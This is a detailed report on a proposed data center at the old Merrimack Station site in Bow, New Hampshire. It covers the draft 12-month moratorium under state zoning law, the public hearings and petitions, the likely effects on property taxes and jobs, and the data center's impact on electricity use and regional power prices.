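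| Proposal | Length | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ayotte's moratorium in the state budget | "A period of years", from July 2027 at the earliest | Alive; the legislature takes up the budget in 2027 |
| Democrats' moratorium bill | 24 months | Planned for the 2027 session |
| Democrats' bill on costs, for 30 MW and above | Not a pause | Planned for the 2027 session |
| Senate Republicans' legislation | Not announced | Carson promised in September to explore it |
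| Warmington's executive order | Temporary, from January 2027 | Ended with her defeat |

Leaders of both parties supported a statewide pause, so it looked far more likely in December than it had in March. But none was in force, and Ayotte's pause could not begin until almost four months after Bow's town meeting in March 2027. A one-year pause adopted at that meeting would cover those months and expire in March 2028.

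## From the September protest to a draft moratorium

While politicians argued about a statewide pause, opponents of the Bow project protested before a select board meeting in September and delivered a petition to the town's planning board in November. By early December the town had a draft ordinance for a 12-month pause. A state law, RSA 674:23, largely determines whether the ordinance could survive a lawsuit and how much it would stop.

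### The protest of September 22

On Tuesday, September 22, protesters stood outside the Bow Municipal Building before that evening's select board meeting. They wanted the town to act before anyone applied to build a data center.

Some of them came from neighboring towns. *'Please, do not allow this to happen'* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that Beth Hamilton-Karas lives just over a mile away in Pembroke, and that a data center on the Merrimack Station land would be closer to her home than to most homes in Bow. Jane Frink of Hooksett, which is downriver, worried that water from the data center would flow to her town. A photograph with Dario's article shows Bow residents protesting that month too.

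People in Pembroke and Hooksett can't vote on a moratorium in Bow. If the project reached the planning board, state law would require the board to consider whether it could affect the region. If so, the board would have to notify the neighboring towns and let them testify, but they could not block the project.

### Two petitions

No Coal, No Gas, a campaign that had long protested against the coal plant, started the online petition *No AI Data Center in Bow, NH* after the town official confirmed the talks. The petition asks town officials to keep AI data centers out for good, "not now, not ever". It lists six groups of concerns, including biased algorithms, privacy and harm to artists. Only the environmental concerns are mainly about a data center's local effects, such as noise, pollution, and heavy use of water and electricity. The others may be good reasons to oppose AI, but they would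 do little to justify a moratorium under RSA 674:23, which is about a town's ability to provide services.

A new group called Protect New Hampshire from Data Centers organized a separate petition for a town-wide vote. The group delivered it to the planning board on November 5 and said more than 800 Bow voters had signed, according to *Bow residents push for town vote on data center moratorium* (Williams, 2026). The group wanted an ordinance that would stop data center permits and construction for at least a year (Williams, 2026), but state law allows no more than a year.

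The figure of 800 comes from the group itself. If it is right, about one in ten Bow residents, including children, signed. That makes the petition a much better guide to local opinion than Nottingham's, which must have drawn most of its signatures from elsewhere. But some signers may have wanted a vote without yet supporting a pause.

The petition could not have forced a vote on a moratorium, which needs the planning board's recommendation no matter how many people sign. Any 25 voters can put an ordinary zoning change on the ballot, but the group delivered its signatures a few days before the period for doing so opened, around November 9. The organizers had to persuade the board, and they seem to have persuaded it at least to hold a hearing.

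### How the planning board came to hold a hearing

The petition was delivered on November 5. The Town of Bow's *Bow Planning Board Meeting Schedule for 2026* (2025) lists that date, along with October 1 and December 3, for reviewing zoning changes. The planning board adopted the schedule ten months before the public heard about the project, so the date of the December hearing probably had more to do with the yearly zoning calendar than with sudden urgency.

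New Hampshire towns must give at least ten days' notice of a zoning hearing, so the board had to announce this one by about November 22. Unless it had started work before the petition arrived, it had less than three weeks to prepare a draft. That may help explain why officials still planned to refine the wording after the hearing.

The board usually meets in the municipal building, and it held its December 2025 zoning hearing in a meeting room there, according to the Town of Bow's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025). It moved the moratorium hearing to the high school.

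WZID's *Bow Planning Board to hold public hearing on moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) summarized both sides on November 30. Supporters of a pause expected data centers to raise electricity costs, use a lot of water, make noise and harm the environment. Granite Shore Power warned that the town could lose tax revenue, jobs and the chance to redevelop the Merrimack Station site if it adopted a moratorium.

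The company had not responded to reporters in September, but its warning linked the moratorium to the old plant's land, which the federal filing had not done. This strengthens the case that Merrimack Station is the intended site but doesn't prove it, because a company with hundreds of acres of former industrial land would have reason to oppose a broad pause on development whatever it planned to build.

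### What counts as "large" and "resource-consuming"

The draft would pause all "Large, Resource Consuming" developments for 12 months, according to WZID. The station's report gives no threshold for size, electricity or water and mentions no exemptions. The draft's wording could cover much more than data centers, including bottling plants, which use a lot of water, and factories that use a lot of power.

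With a broad category, Bow would not have to single out one industry, which could help if the legislature again considered barring special rules for data centers. The category would also cover a project that a developer described as something else, such as a cryptocurrency mine.

The disadvantage is that landowners could not tell whether the pause applied to them. RSA 674:23 requires a moratorium to list the "types or categories of development" it covers, and a developer could argue that the draft's wording is too vague to meet that requirement. A threshold in megawatts would make the scope clearer. The Democrats' proposed bill on costs starts at 30 megawatts, and the common threshold for a hyperscale data center is 100. Either figure would cover the Bow project at 200 or 350 megawatts, but with a threshold of 100, a developer could propose a first stage of 90 and expand later. Bow could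 prevent this by counting every stage planned for the same land.

### What RSA 674:23 requires

The statute lets a town stop issuing building permits, or stop approving subdivisions (divisions of land into lots) and site plans (detailed layouts of proposed developments). The table compares the statute's main requirements, as published by the New Hampshire General Court, with Bow's position in early December.

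| Requirement | Bow in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The planning board recommends the moratorium | The board had held a hearing but had not decided whether to send the question to voters |
| The town's legislative body adopts it | Voters could do so in March 2027 |
| "Unusual circumstances" affect town services and need prompt attention | Open to dispute |
| The town uses the pause to write or change its zoning, master plan, growth controls or capital plan | Possible, if the board commits to a particular task |
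| The planning board makes written findings and attaches them to the ordinance | Required before adoption |
| The term is no longer than one year | The draft's 12 months comply |
| The ordinance lists the kinds of development it covers | "Large, Resource Consuming" needs a definition |
| The ordinance describes the area it covers, if less than the whole town | Needed only if Bow limits the pause to certain land |

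The written findings have to describe the unusual circumstances and recommend a way to correct or relieve them. The board would have to explain what the town cannot currently handle and what it will do about that during the year. Writing that residents are worried about data centers would not be enough.

Bow's phrase is much less precise than the terms of a pause proposed in Pelham, a town on the Massachusetts border. Pelham's planning board recommended a one-year pause on several kinds of housing in the Sherburne Road area, and the town identified the land by tax map and lot number. The findings exempted applications the town had already approved, and the board could end the pause early if circumstances changed.

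A town may exempt developments that would have little or no effect on the problem, or let them go ahead with a special exception or conditional use permit. If Bow keeps its broad category, it could use these provisions to let a small factory expand while the moratorium still applies to a data center.

### Can a project without an application justify a pause?

No application for a data center in Bow had been reported, so a developer could argue that the town had no unusual circumstances to address. The statute's wording gives this argument some support. The circumstances must "affect the ability of the municipality to provide adequate services", in the present tense, and a project that exists only as a grid study doesn't use any services yet.

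The moratorium statute does not mention applications, and requiring a town to receive one before proposing a moratorium would largely defeat the statute's purpose. Another state law, RSA 676:12, generally protects an application from new zoning rules if the planning board gave public notice of the application before the town gave notice of the rules. A moratorium proposed only after an application arrived would often be too late to stop the project that prompted it. A court would therefore have good reason not to read the statute as requiring an application.

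The grid study agreement and the town official's confirmation of talks also give Bow more than a rumor to act on. Nottingham's voters adopted their pause more than three months after the only developer there withdrew. Their vote sets no legal precedent, but it shows that Bow isn't the only town to act without a pending application.

The requirement about services looks harder to meet, because most of the supporters' reasons concern things the town does not provide. Eversource delivers the electricity, so higher bills would hurt residents without making it harder for the town to provide its services. Noise and pollution are good reasons to write stricter zoning, but they are not obviously failures of a town service. Water might count if a data center drew on a public supply, but the argument would be weaker if it took water only from the river.

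Fire protection is probably Bow's best argument for a moratorium. The town had already needed extra equipment for the coal plant. A large data center could bring large battery systems and diesel tanks for backup generators, and the fire department might need new equipment and training. Granite Shore could offer to pay for both. The board would then need to explain why it could not require that payment when it reviewed the project.

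The board also has to connect the moratorium to planning work. Bow was surveying residents for its master plan, a long-term guide to the town's development, in January 2026, according to town minutes. The survey closed that month, well before the data center news. The town could use the year to add a chapter to the plan on large users of power and water, or to write zoning rules for them.

### What Bow's existing rules already cover

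Whether a data center is already legal on the Merrimack Station land depends on how the land is zoned and how Bow's ordinance treats uses it doesn't list. Permission to run a power plant there wouldn't extend to a data center.

McDaniel seemed to assume that zoning would not rule out a data center. When he talked about data centers in September, he did not say that voters would first have to change the zoning. His comments are not a legal ruling, but he sits on the planning board and presumably knows the ordinance well.

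Bow's existing overlay districts for wetlands, floodplains and aquifers add requirements to the ordinary zoning, so they could limit a project that the ordinary zoning allows. Part of a large riverside project could fall within one of these districts, depending on where Granite Shore put the buildings.

A data center would also need site plan approval from the planning board, which examines matters such as drainage, traffic, noise and emergency access. The board can hire experts at the applicant's expense and attach conditions to an approval. But it has to apply the current rules, and it can't reject a project that meets them just because its members dislike data centers. It generally has 65 days to decide after accepting a complete application, unless the applicant agrees to more time.

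Bow last revised its site plan regulations in October 2016, according to the town's *Ordinances and Regulations*. It last revised its separate ordinance for the Business Development District in 2013. Those rules were probably not written with a 350-megawatt data center in mind. A pause would give the town time to decide, for example, whether to allow data centers at all and how loud one could be at the property line. Ordinary review could not settle those questions because it starts from the existing rules.

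RSA 674:23 covers only local permits and approvals, so Granite Shore could continue its grid studies, look for a tenant and design the buildings during a moratorium. Those steps could take much of the year anyway, so a 12-month pause might cause little delay for a project this early. The permanent rules that followed could matter far more to the company.

### Applications filed before or during the pause

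Under RSA 676:12, the moratorium generally could not affect a data center application if the planning board had given notice of the application before the town gave notice of the proposed moratorium. If the board gave notice later, the application would not have that protection, even if the town had not yet voted on the moratorium.

The deadline had probably passed for Granite Shore by the time of the hearing. The board's 2026 schedule required applications by October 22 for the November 19 meeting and by November 19 for the December 17 meeting. The town had to post notice of the moratorium hearing by about November 22, but it would normally have announced applications for the December 17 meeting in early December, which was too late. To be safe, the company would have needed to apply by October 22, two weeks before the petition reached the board.

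The law also protects a project that has entered design review, an optional early stage in which the board notifies neighbors and discusses the details. To keep that protection, the developer must file a full application within 12 months of the end of the review. An informal conversation about procedure, like the one Moulton requested in Nottingham, does not protect a project, and neither do talks with town officials or a grid study.

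A different part of RSA 676:12 covers building permits in the 120 days before town meeting, a period that began around November 9 for the meeting on March 9, 2027. If someone applies for a permit after the town has given notice of a zoning change that would forbid the project, the building inspector has to withhold the permit until the vote. This would give Bow some protection during the winter, before any moratorium took effect, provided a court treated the moratorium as a zoning change. That seems likely, since Bow is putting it through the same hearings as its other zoning amendments.

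The draft should also make clear whether the planning board can accept applications during the pause. RSA 674:23 allows a town to stop granting approvals but does not mention applications. Suppose Granite Shore filed a complete application in the summer of 2027 and the board gave notice of it. If the town did not announce its permanent rules until December, the company could argue that RSA 676:12 protected it from those rules. It would still have to wait for the pause to end but might then get a decision under the old rules. Bow could reduce this risk by refusing to process applications for the paused developments or by announcing its permanent rules early.

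### The vote and the March 2028 deadline

Bow's last round of zoning changes shows how a moratorium could reach the ballot. The planning board held hearings on December 18, 2025, and January 8, 2026, and then prepared a final version of the amendments for the warrant, the official list of questions for town meeting, according to the Town of Bow's *2026 Proposed Zoning Ordinance Amendments*. Each ballot question, as printed in the Town of Bow's *2026 Proposed Zoning Amendments Voter Guide* (2026), was whether voters favored the amendment as the planning board had proposed it.

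The board votes on which amendments to send to the ballot. In January 2026 McDaniel made the motion for one, and it passed unanimously. He could also have a vote on the moratorium.

If voters adopted a one-year pause on March 9, 2027, it would end around March 9, 2028. The next regular town meeting would fall on March 14, the second Tuesday of that month, so the pause could expire five days before voters had a chance to adopt permanent rules.

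The gap probably would not matter if the planning board finished the permanent rules on time. Once the town gave notice of those rules, RSA 676:12 would prevent a developer from avoiding them by filing in those last few days. The building inspector would also have to withhold any permit that the new rules would forbid. If the town followed last year's calendar, the first hearing would be in mid-December 2027, so the board would have about nine months after the March vote to study the issue and write the rules. A special town meeting before the pause ended would avoid the gap but leave less time for the work.

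If the board missed that deadline, it could not simply ask voters for another year, because a second moratorium must rest on "circumstances that did not exist at the time of any prior ordinance". Bow might cite an application filed by Granite Shore in 2028 as a new circumstance, but the company could answer that the first moratorium was already about the prospect of that project. A broad description of the problem in Bow's first findings would make it harder for the town to argue later that the circumstances were new.

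Pelham's select board adopted a temporary growth management ordinance for the Sherburne Road area in March 2023 and extended it for a second year in March 2024, according to the Town of Pelham's *Planning Board*. This is not a safe model for Bow, because the ordinance's name suggests that the extension may have relied on RSA 674:22, a separate law that lets towns control the pace of growth. An extension is also not necessarily legal just because nobody overturned it.

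### Limits from outside the town

The legislature could override a local pause, as the House's version of SB 439 might have done. No 2026 federal measure appears to prevent a town from adopting one. FERC's order on large loads in New England covers grid connections and does not give a data center permission to build on a particular site.

Some opponents of data centers want the federal government to impose a temporary national moratorium. *Bans and Moratoriums*, by the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of large AI companies, argues for one because developers sometimes respond to local opposition by moving to a nearby place with weaker rules. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same air and water.

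A project in Bow would be harder to move. Granite Shore already owns the land, and few other sites in the state have comparable transmission lines. The company bought several other power plants in the same deal, so it may have alternatives, but a different connection point would probably need a new grid study. That study could take so long that waiting out a one-year pause in Bow would be easier.

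## The public hearing of December 3, 2026

Most of the people in the Bow High School auditorium that Thursday night opposed a data center, according to WZID. About half a dozen Bow residents asked the town to consider one as a source of jobs and tax relief. Officials postponed a decision on the moratorium until after a second hearing, on January 7, 2027.

Wisniewski reported that a dozen other protesters stood outside with Heather Johnston, holding signs that denounced artificial intelligence. Johnston's own sign was about the missing renewable energy park that Granite Shore had promised for its land, so a new factory there might bother her just as much. The other protesters' objections to AI, like most of those in the online petition, would apply to a data center in any town.

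The audience included people from elsewhere in New Hampshire. WZID identified the half dozen who spoke in favor of a data center as Bow residents but did not say where the opponents lived, so the majority in the auditorium may not reflect what most Bow voters think. Hearings also tend to attract people with strong views, and the opponents had been organizing since September. The petition for a town vote is probably better evidence of local opinion.

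### Views on a data center and views on a pause

WZID reported that a majority opposed a data center, but the draft ordinance proposes a 12-month pause. The station did not report how many people supported or opposed the pause itself.

Someone who wants no data center in Bow would probably vote for the pause but might find it too weak, since it would end after a year. Other residents might accept a data center under strict enough rules and want the year to write them. Someone who hopes for the tax revenue could also support a pause to allow time for those rules, or oppose it for fear that the company would give up on Bow.

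The half dozen residents asked the town to consider a data center, but they may not have wanted it to reject the pause. Granite Shore came closer to opposing the pause when it warned earlier about lost jobs and tax revenue.

The hope of tax relief predated the hearing. In September, Ronald Jobel, who pays around $11,000 a year in property tax, told the Concord Monitor that it would be great if money from a data center kept taxes stable for "a couple or five years".

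### The second hearing and the March ballot

Officials said they would refine the draft before the January hearing. WZID did not report which parts they meant to change, but the undefined phrase "Large, Resource Consuming" is the obvious one to fix first. Because of the ten-day notice rule, the town had until about December 27 to settle on new wording.

If a planning board makes a substantive change to a zoning proposal after a hearing, state law requires another hearing at least 14 days after the previous one. If the board made another such change after January 7, it could not hold a third hearing before January 21, which would leave little time to finish the ballot for the March 9 town meeting.

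After the January hearing, the board will decide whether to put the question to voters. It could decide the same night, as it did with another zoning amendment in January 2026, according to minutes from the Town of Bow. A moratorium may take longer because the board also has to agree on written findings.

The petition deadline was around December 9, four weeks before the second hearing. Opponents who wanted a permanent ban therefore had to decide whether to file a petition before they knew whether the board would let voters consider even a temporary pause.

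## Would a data center lower Bow's taxes and bring jobs?

Ronald Jobel, who can see the old coal plant from his home in Bow, supports a data center there mainly because it might lower his property tax bill of about $11,000 a year. *Tax relief or environmental threat?* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found residents divided within days of the news. Van Mosher had not made up his mind, but he told the Concord Monitor that it was "close-minded" to say no without doing any homework and that the town should look closely at any chance to lower taxes.

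Any tax savings would depend on how much taxable value a data center added. New Hampshire probably would not tax the computers, which can be the most expensive part of a data center. The project could therefore add far less to the tax base than it cost to build and equip.

### How far the rate could fall

Kip McDaniel, the select board's chair, told the Concord Monitor that Bow's real estate is worth $2.5 billion, which allows a rough estimate of a data center's effect on tax bills. A rate of $20 per $1,000 would raise $50 million from that base. If the town still needed $50 million after a data center added $250 million of taxable value, the rate would drop to $18.18 and Jobel's bill to $10,000. With $1 billion of new value, the rate would be $14.29 and the bill about $7,860.

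Bow's official tax base is smaller. The New Hampshire Department of Revenue Administration put it at $1.99 billion in 2025, including utility property, and the town raised $39.4 million at a rate of $20.05. With a smaller base, any new taxpayer would affect the rate more. But two parts of the rate, $1.64 for the county and $1.21 for the state education tax, would hardly change. Merrimack County divides its tax among towns by property value, so Bow's share would grow with its tax base, and the state education tax has the same rate everywhere. Only the remaining $17.20, for the town and its schools, would fall much.

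The table keeps total town and school taxes at about $34.3 million a year and does not change the other two tax rates. The amounts of new property value are illustrative because Granite Shore Power has not published a value for its project.

| New taxable value | Tax rate per $1,000 | Jobel's bill | Yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20.05 | $11,000 | |
| $50 million | $19.63 | $10,770 | $230 |
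| $100 million | $19.23 | $10,550 | $450 |
| $250 million | $18.13 | $9,950 | $1,050 |
| $500 million | $16.60 | $9,110 | $1,890 |
| $1 billion | $14.31 | $7,850 | $3,150 |

The two corrections nearly cancel out, so the results are close to the rough ones.

A recent case in Portsmouth suggests that this method works. The City of Portsmouth (2025) reported that nearly $200 million of new development kept its tax rate 23 cents per $1,000 lower than it would otherwise have been, which is about what the method would predict for a city with a $10.3 billion tax base. In Bow, the same amount of development would lower the rate by about $1.57 per $1,000. Portsmouth's taxes still went up because the new development offset only 41% of the planned increase.

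Jobel hoped for a few years of stable taxes, a more modest goal than a permanent cut. Local property taxes across New Hampshire rose 47.5% from 2016 to 2025, according to the New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute's *Property Taxes in New Hampshire* (2026), or about 4.4% a year. If Jobel's bill grew at that pace, $250 million of new value would keep it below $11,000 for a little over two years, and $500 million would do so for more than four. The savings might last longer, because taxes on new buildings made up part of the statewide increase, so existing owners' bills probably rose more slowly.

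The typical property tax bill in Bow appears to have risen with the 2024 revaluation. The tax rate fell that year from $27.81 to $19.78 per $1,000 of assessed value, according to the Town of Bow's *Assessing*. But the median assessment rose from 63.2% of market value to 98.2%, according to the town's rate history. These figures imply that the tax on a typical property rose from about $17.60 to $19.40 per $1,000 of market value. That increase of roughly 10% may help explain why tax relief appeals to people in Bow.

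### Why the computers probably would not count

New Hampshire taxes land and buildings but not most of the machines inside them. Towns used to tax factory machinery too. In 1970 the legislature removed the word "machinery" from the statute and created a state tax on business profits instead, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Crown Paper Co. v. City of Berlin* (Broderick, 1997).

The Berlin case shows how much money can depend on this rule. The city had assessed a pulp mill and related property at about $153 million for 1994, and the owner argued that $101 million of that came from machinery and other property the city could not tax. The trial judge sided with the city on nearly all of it, reasoning that the disputed items were not machinery because they had no moving parts. The Supreme Court rejected that definition. It held that factory machinery includes machines designed for use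 in a mill or factory, even if they are attached to the building, and told the trial court to review the items one by one.

A data center might not count as a factory, but its computers would probably not be taxed anyway. The closest precedent is another state Supreme Court opinion, Bassett (2017), in *DirecTV, Inc. v. Town of New Hampton*. DirecTV, a satellite television company, had turned an old woolen mill into a station for sending programs to its satellites. New Hampton taxed the company's six large antennas, which stood on concrete pads, and dozens of backup batteries on steel racks. The trial judge allowed the tax because the equipment was essential to the station.

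The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Bassett explained that the question is whether an item has become a permanent part of the land or building, and that the business needing it isn't enough. DirecTV could take down an antenna in about five days, and the building would still be useful to someone else.

That reasoning fits data center computers well. They sit on racks, companies replace them regularly, and they would work in another suitable building. In 1975, the court let a town tax ski lifts because the slope made them useful there. Bow could argue that the site's grid connection does the same for the computers. But New Hampton lost to DirecTV even though the company had also chosen the town for its location.

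Machinery that generates, supplies or distributes electric power is taxed as real estate under state law, unless it serves only as an emergency source, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Persons and Property Liable to Taxation*. The table applies these rules to the main parts of a data center. No court has yet ruled on how they apply to a large data center in New Hampshire, so some of the table's entries are predictions.

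| Part of a data center | Would Bow be able to tax it? |
| --- | --- |
| Land and buildings | Yes |
| Computers on racks | Probably not |
| Backup batteries on racks | Probably not, after the DirecTV ruling |
| Generators that run only in emergencies | No |
| A power plant on the site | Yes |
| Substation and transformers | Probably, as equipment that supplies or distributes power |
| Cooling equipment | Unclear; it may depend on whether it serves the building or only the computers |

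An owner could lose the exemption for backup generators by also running them to sell power or to earn payments for relieving the grid.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, but its tax revenue is a poor guide to what Bow could expect because the county taxes the computers as well as the buildings. Bow could not adopt such a tax by a local vote, because New Hampshire towns can tax only what state law authorizes. The New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute explained that towns also can't make up the difference by charging businesses a higher rate than homeowners.

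If a data center cost $3 billion and computers made up two thirds of that, Bow could add at most about $1 billion to its tax base, and less if the building would sell for less than it cost. But computers lose value quickly, so the rule excluding them would give the town a steadier tax base.

The coal plant is a misleading precedent for the same reason. New Hampshire taxes a power plant's turbines and generators, so most of the investment in a plant can be taxed. Some towns with a lot of utility property have low tax rates. Utility property made up 35% of the tax base in Seabrook, which has a nuclear plant, and 31% in Newington. Their 2025 rates were $12.40 and $7.88, according to the New Hampshire Department of Revenue Administration, while the state average was $15.83. But utility property was also 28% of the base in Berlin, where the rate was $33.60. A large taxpayer helps lower a town's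 rate, but the rate also depends on how much the town spends and what the rest of its property is worth.

### What else could shrink the saving

Bow would first have to value the building and defend that value. Sales of large data centers in New Hampshire would be rare or nonexistent, so appraisers would rely more on construction costs or on the income the property could earn. Those methods can produce very different values. In the Berlin case, the trial judge preferred the city's cost-based valuation of the mill to the owner's income-based one, while the judge in the Merrimack Station dispute preferred the company's appraiser. The Supreme Court upheld both choices, so Bow could not count on winning with either method. The town has already paid refunds for one overvaluation, including a $10 million settlement.

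Relying on one taxpayer would add to that risk. A data center assessed at $1 billion would make up a third of Bow's tax base. If its assessed value later fell by half and spending stayed the same, Jobel's bill would rise from about $7,850 to $9,110. He would still pay less than he does now, but the town might have raised its spending by then because of the extra revenue.

The town could also give up some of the revenue. Lawmakers rejected the phased-in taxes in HB 1739, but under an existing law, voters can adopt a tax exemption for new commercial or industrial construction, according to Counsel Stack's *New Hampshire § 72:81 (Property Tax Exemption)* (2026). The exemption applies to municipal and local school taxes, which make up 86% of Bow's rate and are the only parts a new taxpayer would lower much. Even a partial exemption would reduce the savings in the table. A company may ask for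 an exemption, but voters could refuse.

Some of the new revenue might have to go to roads and water pipes first. In 2018, Bow voters created a tax increment district along Route 3A and in the Bow Mills area, according to the Town of Bow's *Bow Business Corridor TIF Advisory Board*. The town can use taxes from new development in the district to pay for local improvements, including public water and better highway access. If the data center's land were in the district, the town could spend some of the center's taxes on those projects. Residents and businesses might benefit from the improvements, but that money would not lower their tax bills.

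A possible cut in state school aid is a smaller problem. Bow keeps the state education tax it collects, and the state pays the rest of what it owes the town for basic education. A data center worth $250 million would pay about $300,000 a year in this tax, but the state could reduce its aid by a similar amount. The savings in the table already exclude that $300,000.

Finally, a data center could cost the town money. The New Hampshire Municipal Association warned that data centers could strain water systems and other infrastructure, according to the fiscal note in the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1739-FN* (2026). The association could not estimate the cost because it would depend on the location, size and number of projects.

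Added costs would probably not cancel all the tax savings from a large project. If the project added $250 million in taxable value, Bow would have to spend about $4.3 million more a year to wipe out the savings. That is more than a third of the town's $11.4 million operating budget after it finished paying the settlement. One site is unlikely to cost that much every year, even if it requires expensive new fire equipment. If the project added only $50 million in taxable value, about $860,000 a year in extra spending would cancel the savings.

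### Jobs

The jobs argument looks weaker than the tax argument. Granite Shore has warned of lost jobs, but there is no public estimate of how many people a data center in Bow would employ. Large data centers generally need many more workers during construction than afterward, when the staff maintains the computers, power and cooling systems and guards the site.

Tom Moulton, the businessman behind the Nottingham proposal, expected to spend tens of millions of dollars and create only a few permanent jobs on the site, according to the Granite Post's *Nottingham data center plan withdrawn. Seacoast businessman explains why*. He had no obvious reason to understate the number of jobs. A hyperscale data center in Bow would need more staff and much more construction than a converted warehouse like his. But a center that uses ten times as much electricity does not need ten times as many employees,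 because most of the electricity runs computers and cooling equipment.

Bow has no close example to study. New Hampshire had 10 data centers in September 2026, mostly around Manchester, and none were in Merrimack County, according to the Concord Monitor.

Many of the jobs could also go to people from elsewhere. Construction crews can commute from Concord or Manchester or come from out of state, and they leave when the work is done. If a data center had 100 permanent employees and one in ten lived in Bow, it would employ ten residents of a town of 8,200. Those jobs could matter a great deal to the people who got them but would do little for the local economy. Electricians and other contractors might also get steady maintenance work.

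HB 1739 would have required developers to meet minimum standards for job creation, including living wages and apprenticeships, and to help pay for college programs in fields such as data center operations and cybersecurity. Those conditions suggest even lawmakers who wanted to attract data centers did not expect good local jobs to follow automatically. Because the bill died, Bow would have to seek similar promises itself.

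The tax argument for a data center is strongest if the project creates few jobs, because a small workforce would bring few new children into the schools. Local education makes up about 63% of Bow's tax rate. New housing with the same assessed value would probably cost the town more to serve.

### Solar, batteries and other uses of the site

A solar farm would probably add less to the tax base than a hyperscale data center, because it would cost much less to build. But Bow could tax a larger share of that cost, because solar panels generate electricity and so fall under the same rule as a power plant's machinery. If a $100 million solar and battery project were fully taxable, it would save Jobel about $450 a year. If computers made up two thirds of a data center's cost, the data center would have to cost $300 million to save him as much.

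The solar project might not be fully taxable. The *New Hampshire Statutes* include exemptions for solar energy and electricity storage, and a separate system of negotiated payments for renewable power plants. The saving would depend on which of these applied and what Bow agreed to. A solar farm would also need few workers once it was running, so neither project looks like a major source of permanent jobs.

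A factory might employ more people than either. New Hampshire would tax the building but not most of the machinery. The town's 15 years of trying to attract businesses suggest that it would be hard to find a company that wants to build a factory there.

For people who doubt that another project is coming, the relevant comparison is between a data center and the site as it is now. At the 2025 tax rate, Granite Shore's property would bring in less than $180,000 a year based on its 2023 value. A project with $50 million of taxable value would bring in more than five times as much. Bow could therefore collect more from the site without a hyperscale data center, but only if someone builds something else there.

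### Can the town rely on the company?

Lyn Lull does not trust data center companies to help the town. "These places do not invest in the towns," she told the Concord Monitor. She thinks companies may spend a little to get established but stop caring once they know the town can't make them leave.

A supporter could answer that Bow would bill the owner for property taxes every year, as it does Jobel, and could collect them whether or not the company cared about the town. Bow could also ask for payments or training programs in a written agreement before approving a project.

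Lull's worry still applies to unwritten promises and to how hard a company would fight its assessment. A company might also leave. DirecTV avoided tax on its antennas and batteries partly because it could take them with it, and a data center's owner could also take the computers. Bow could still tax the building, but it might be worth much less empty than with a tenant.

Kevin and Anne McManus, who have lived in Bow for more than 30 years, oppose a data center even if it would lower their taxes, according to Dario (2026), in *It was a revenue-generating power plant*.

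A one-year pause could give undecided residents like Mosher time to get better numbers. The most useful would be the project's estimated value without its computers and any tax exemption the company planned to request. If the pause delayed a $250 million addition to the tax base by a full year, it would cost Jobel about $1,050, though grid studies and design might take much of that year anyway.

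## Would a data center raise electricity bills or harm the river and neighbors?

Bow would collect the property taxes from a data center, but electricity customers across New England would share its effect on power prices. Pembroke, across the river, and Hooksett, downstream, could get some of the noise or pollution without any of the tax savings. A project could therefore benefit Ronald Jobel even if it hurt the rest of the state.

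### How much electricity is 350 megawatts?

The project would use about 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year if it drew a constant 200 megawatts, or about 3.07 million at 350 megawatts. New Hampshire's homes and businesses use roughly 11 million a year, so one data center could raise the state's consumption by 16% to 28%.

Those are upper limits, because data centers don't run at full power all the time. Walsh (2026), in *H.727*, told Vermont senators that a 100-megawatt center uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 80% of what it would use at full power. At that rate, a 350-megawatt project would still use 45% as much electricity as all of Vermont buys.

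The project looks much smaller compared with the whole region. *ISO New England Regional Update* (Johnson, 2026), a September presentation in Concord, gave forecasts of peak demand, which is the most power the six states need at any one time.

| | 350 MW | 200 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly use at full power | 3.07 million MWh | 1.75 million MWh |
| Yearly use at 80% of full power | 2.45 million MWh | 1.40 million MWh |
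| Compared with New Hampshire's yearly use, at full power | about 28% | about 16% |
| Compared with New England's 2026 summer peak (25,228 MW) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Compared with New England's 2026 winter peak (20,483 MW) | 1.7% | 1.0% |

ISO New England expects summer peak electricity demand to grow by about 180 megawatts a year until 2035. The Bow project could add two years' worth of that growth at once. The forecast probably doesn't include the project, since ISO New England says it counts large projects only if they have formal transmission study agreements, and the forecast showed none in New Hampshire.

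The coal plant's output is a poor guide to how much power the site would now take from the grid. By 2023 the plant was running less than 10% of the time, so it could have produced at most about 410,000 megawatt-hours a year. A 350-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use more than seven times that much.

### How a large new customer can raise bills

Energy makes up 55% of New England's wholesale power costs, transmission 30% and capacity 12%, according to Power Advisory's *Public Transmission Financing in New England* (2026). A data center could affect all three.

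ISO-NE runs the cheapest available power plants first and adds costlier ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If a data center's demand requires a costlier plant, everyone who buys at the market price pays more, including the suppliers that serve households.

The size of the increase depends on the hour. In mild weather, the next plant the grid would use is often another gas plant with similar costs. In very cold weather, homes and power plants compete for gas from the same pipelines, and the grid may need expensive oil-fired plants. A data center would keep drawing power through those hours unless something made it stop.

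If electricity prices rose by $1 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $7 more a year. That is small next to the $1,050 Jobel would save if the project added $250 million to Bow's tax base. But the same increase would cost New Hampshire's electricity customers about $11 million a year, while a data center worth $250 million would pay about $4.5 million in property tax. An increase of 41 cents per megawatt-hour would cost the state's customers as much as the project paid in tax, not counting the cost to customers in the other five New England states.

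The actual increase could be larger or smaller than either figure, depending largely on whether companies build new power plants. ISO-NE's *Informational Report* (2026) cites contract prices above $68 per megawatt-hour for 2030 and analyses showing that market revenue nearly covers the cost of a new gas plant. But investors may be less confident. In *ISO-NE aims at market reforms that enable power plant investment*, published on the morning of the Bow hearing, Howland (2026) reports that Andrew Gilbert of Energy Capital Partners called New England "a really tough place" to invest and thought new gas plants unlikely. Gilbert expected existing plants to become more valuable. If he is right, a large new customer could push prices up for longer.

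Capacity payments depend on ISO-NE's forecast of peak demand, plus a safety margin. A higher forecast can raise the price paid to every plant, not just the additional ones. The region has already bought capacity through May 2028, so the Bow project would affect these payments only after that, if at all.

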